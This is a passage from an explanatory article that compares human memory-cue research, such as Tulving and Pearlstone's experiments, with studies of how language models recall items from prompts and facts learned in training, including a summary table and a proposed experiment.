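The cue brings back items that seemed lost, as Tulving and Pearlstone found in people, but Li and Wang's measurements suggest a different mechanism in the model. If the cue had made the original items accessible again, the model's attention to them should have risen. Instead, it fell to 0.42 times the normal level in the later layers. Li and Wang conclude that the model writes a new copy of the items near the end of the prompt and reads from that copy, while the original items remain suppressed.

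A person can consult a list they wrote on paper, but that is different from remembering the items unaided. The two are hard to separate in a model, because it can read whatever it has written, including the facts it lists while thinking.

Reminders can also work in other tasks. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models followed an instruction less often, by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, when the prompt also gave them other work. A more prominent reminder of the instruction removed nearly all of that drop.

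Results like these don't necessarily carry over from one model to another. Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, tested whether models, like people, remember something less well after denying a false statement about it than after confirming a true one. ChatGPT-3.5 showed this effect, GPT-4o mini showed a marginal effect, and Llama 3 70B showed none.

### From lists to facts learned in training

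A model can attend directly to the words of a list as long as they are still in the prompt. A fact learned in training, such as the one about Oasis, is stored in the weights, where no one can locate it as a sentence, and the model may never have linked it to the words in the question. A cue that helps a model recall an item from a list may therefore not help it recall a fact from training.

The table sorts the human findings by how well they carry over to each case. "Untested" means there seems to be no direct test so far.

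| Finding in people | Items in the prompt | Facts or words from training |
|---|---|---|
| A cue related in meaning helps | Holds in Mistral-7B, but guessing may explain part of it | Holds, although models may also infer the answer |
| A cue related in sound or spelling helps | Fails for rhymes in Mistral-7B | Holds for first letters; rhymes untested |
| A cue works best if it was present during learning | Slight sign in Mistral-7B | Holds in small models trained on invented facts |
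| A cue with many connections causes more errors | Holds for false pairings in GPT-4.1 | Untested |
| Dwelling on one item makes the others harder to recall | Holds in Qwen2.5 | Untested |
| New material disrupts old more than old disrupts new | Fails in all 39 models tested | Untested |
| People can sense that an answer is near | No sign in most wrong answers | Untested; models do have signals for familiar names |

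Some training results resemble human forgetting but don't fit any of these rows. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, studied abilities that models seemed to have lost after further training on other tasks. Giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning, which is like a hint, restored its performance, but so did adding a meaningless ending to the instruction. The human experiments have no parallel for the second result, because their cues were always related to the missing word.

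The most direct test of the question about Oasis would be to repeat Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment with facts from training in place of a list. Researchers could train a model on invented bands from several invented cities, varying the text enough for the model to learn the facts well. They would then ask it to name all the bands, with or without the city names as cues. Since the weights would be identical in both conditions, any difference would have to come from the cue. A second model, trained on the same cities but not on the bands, would show how many names a model could guess from the cue alone.
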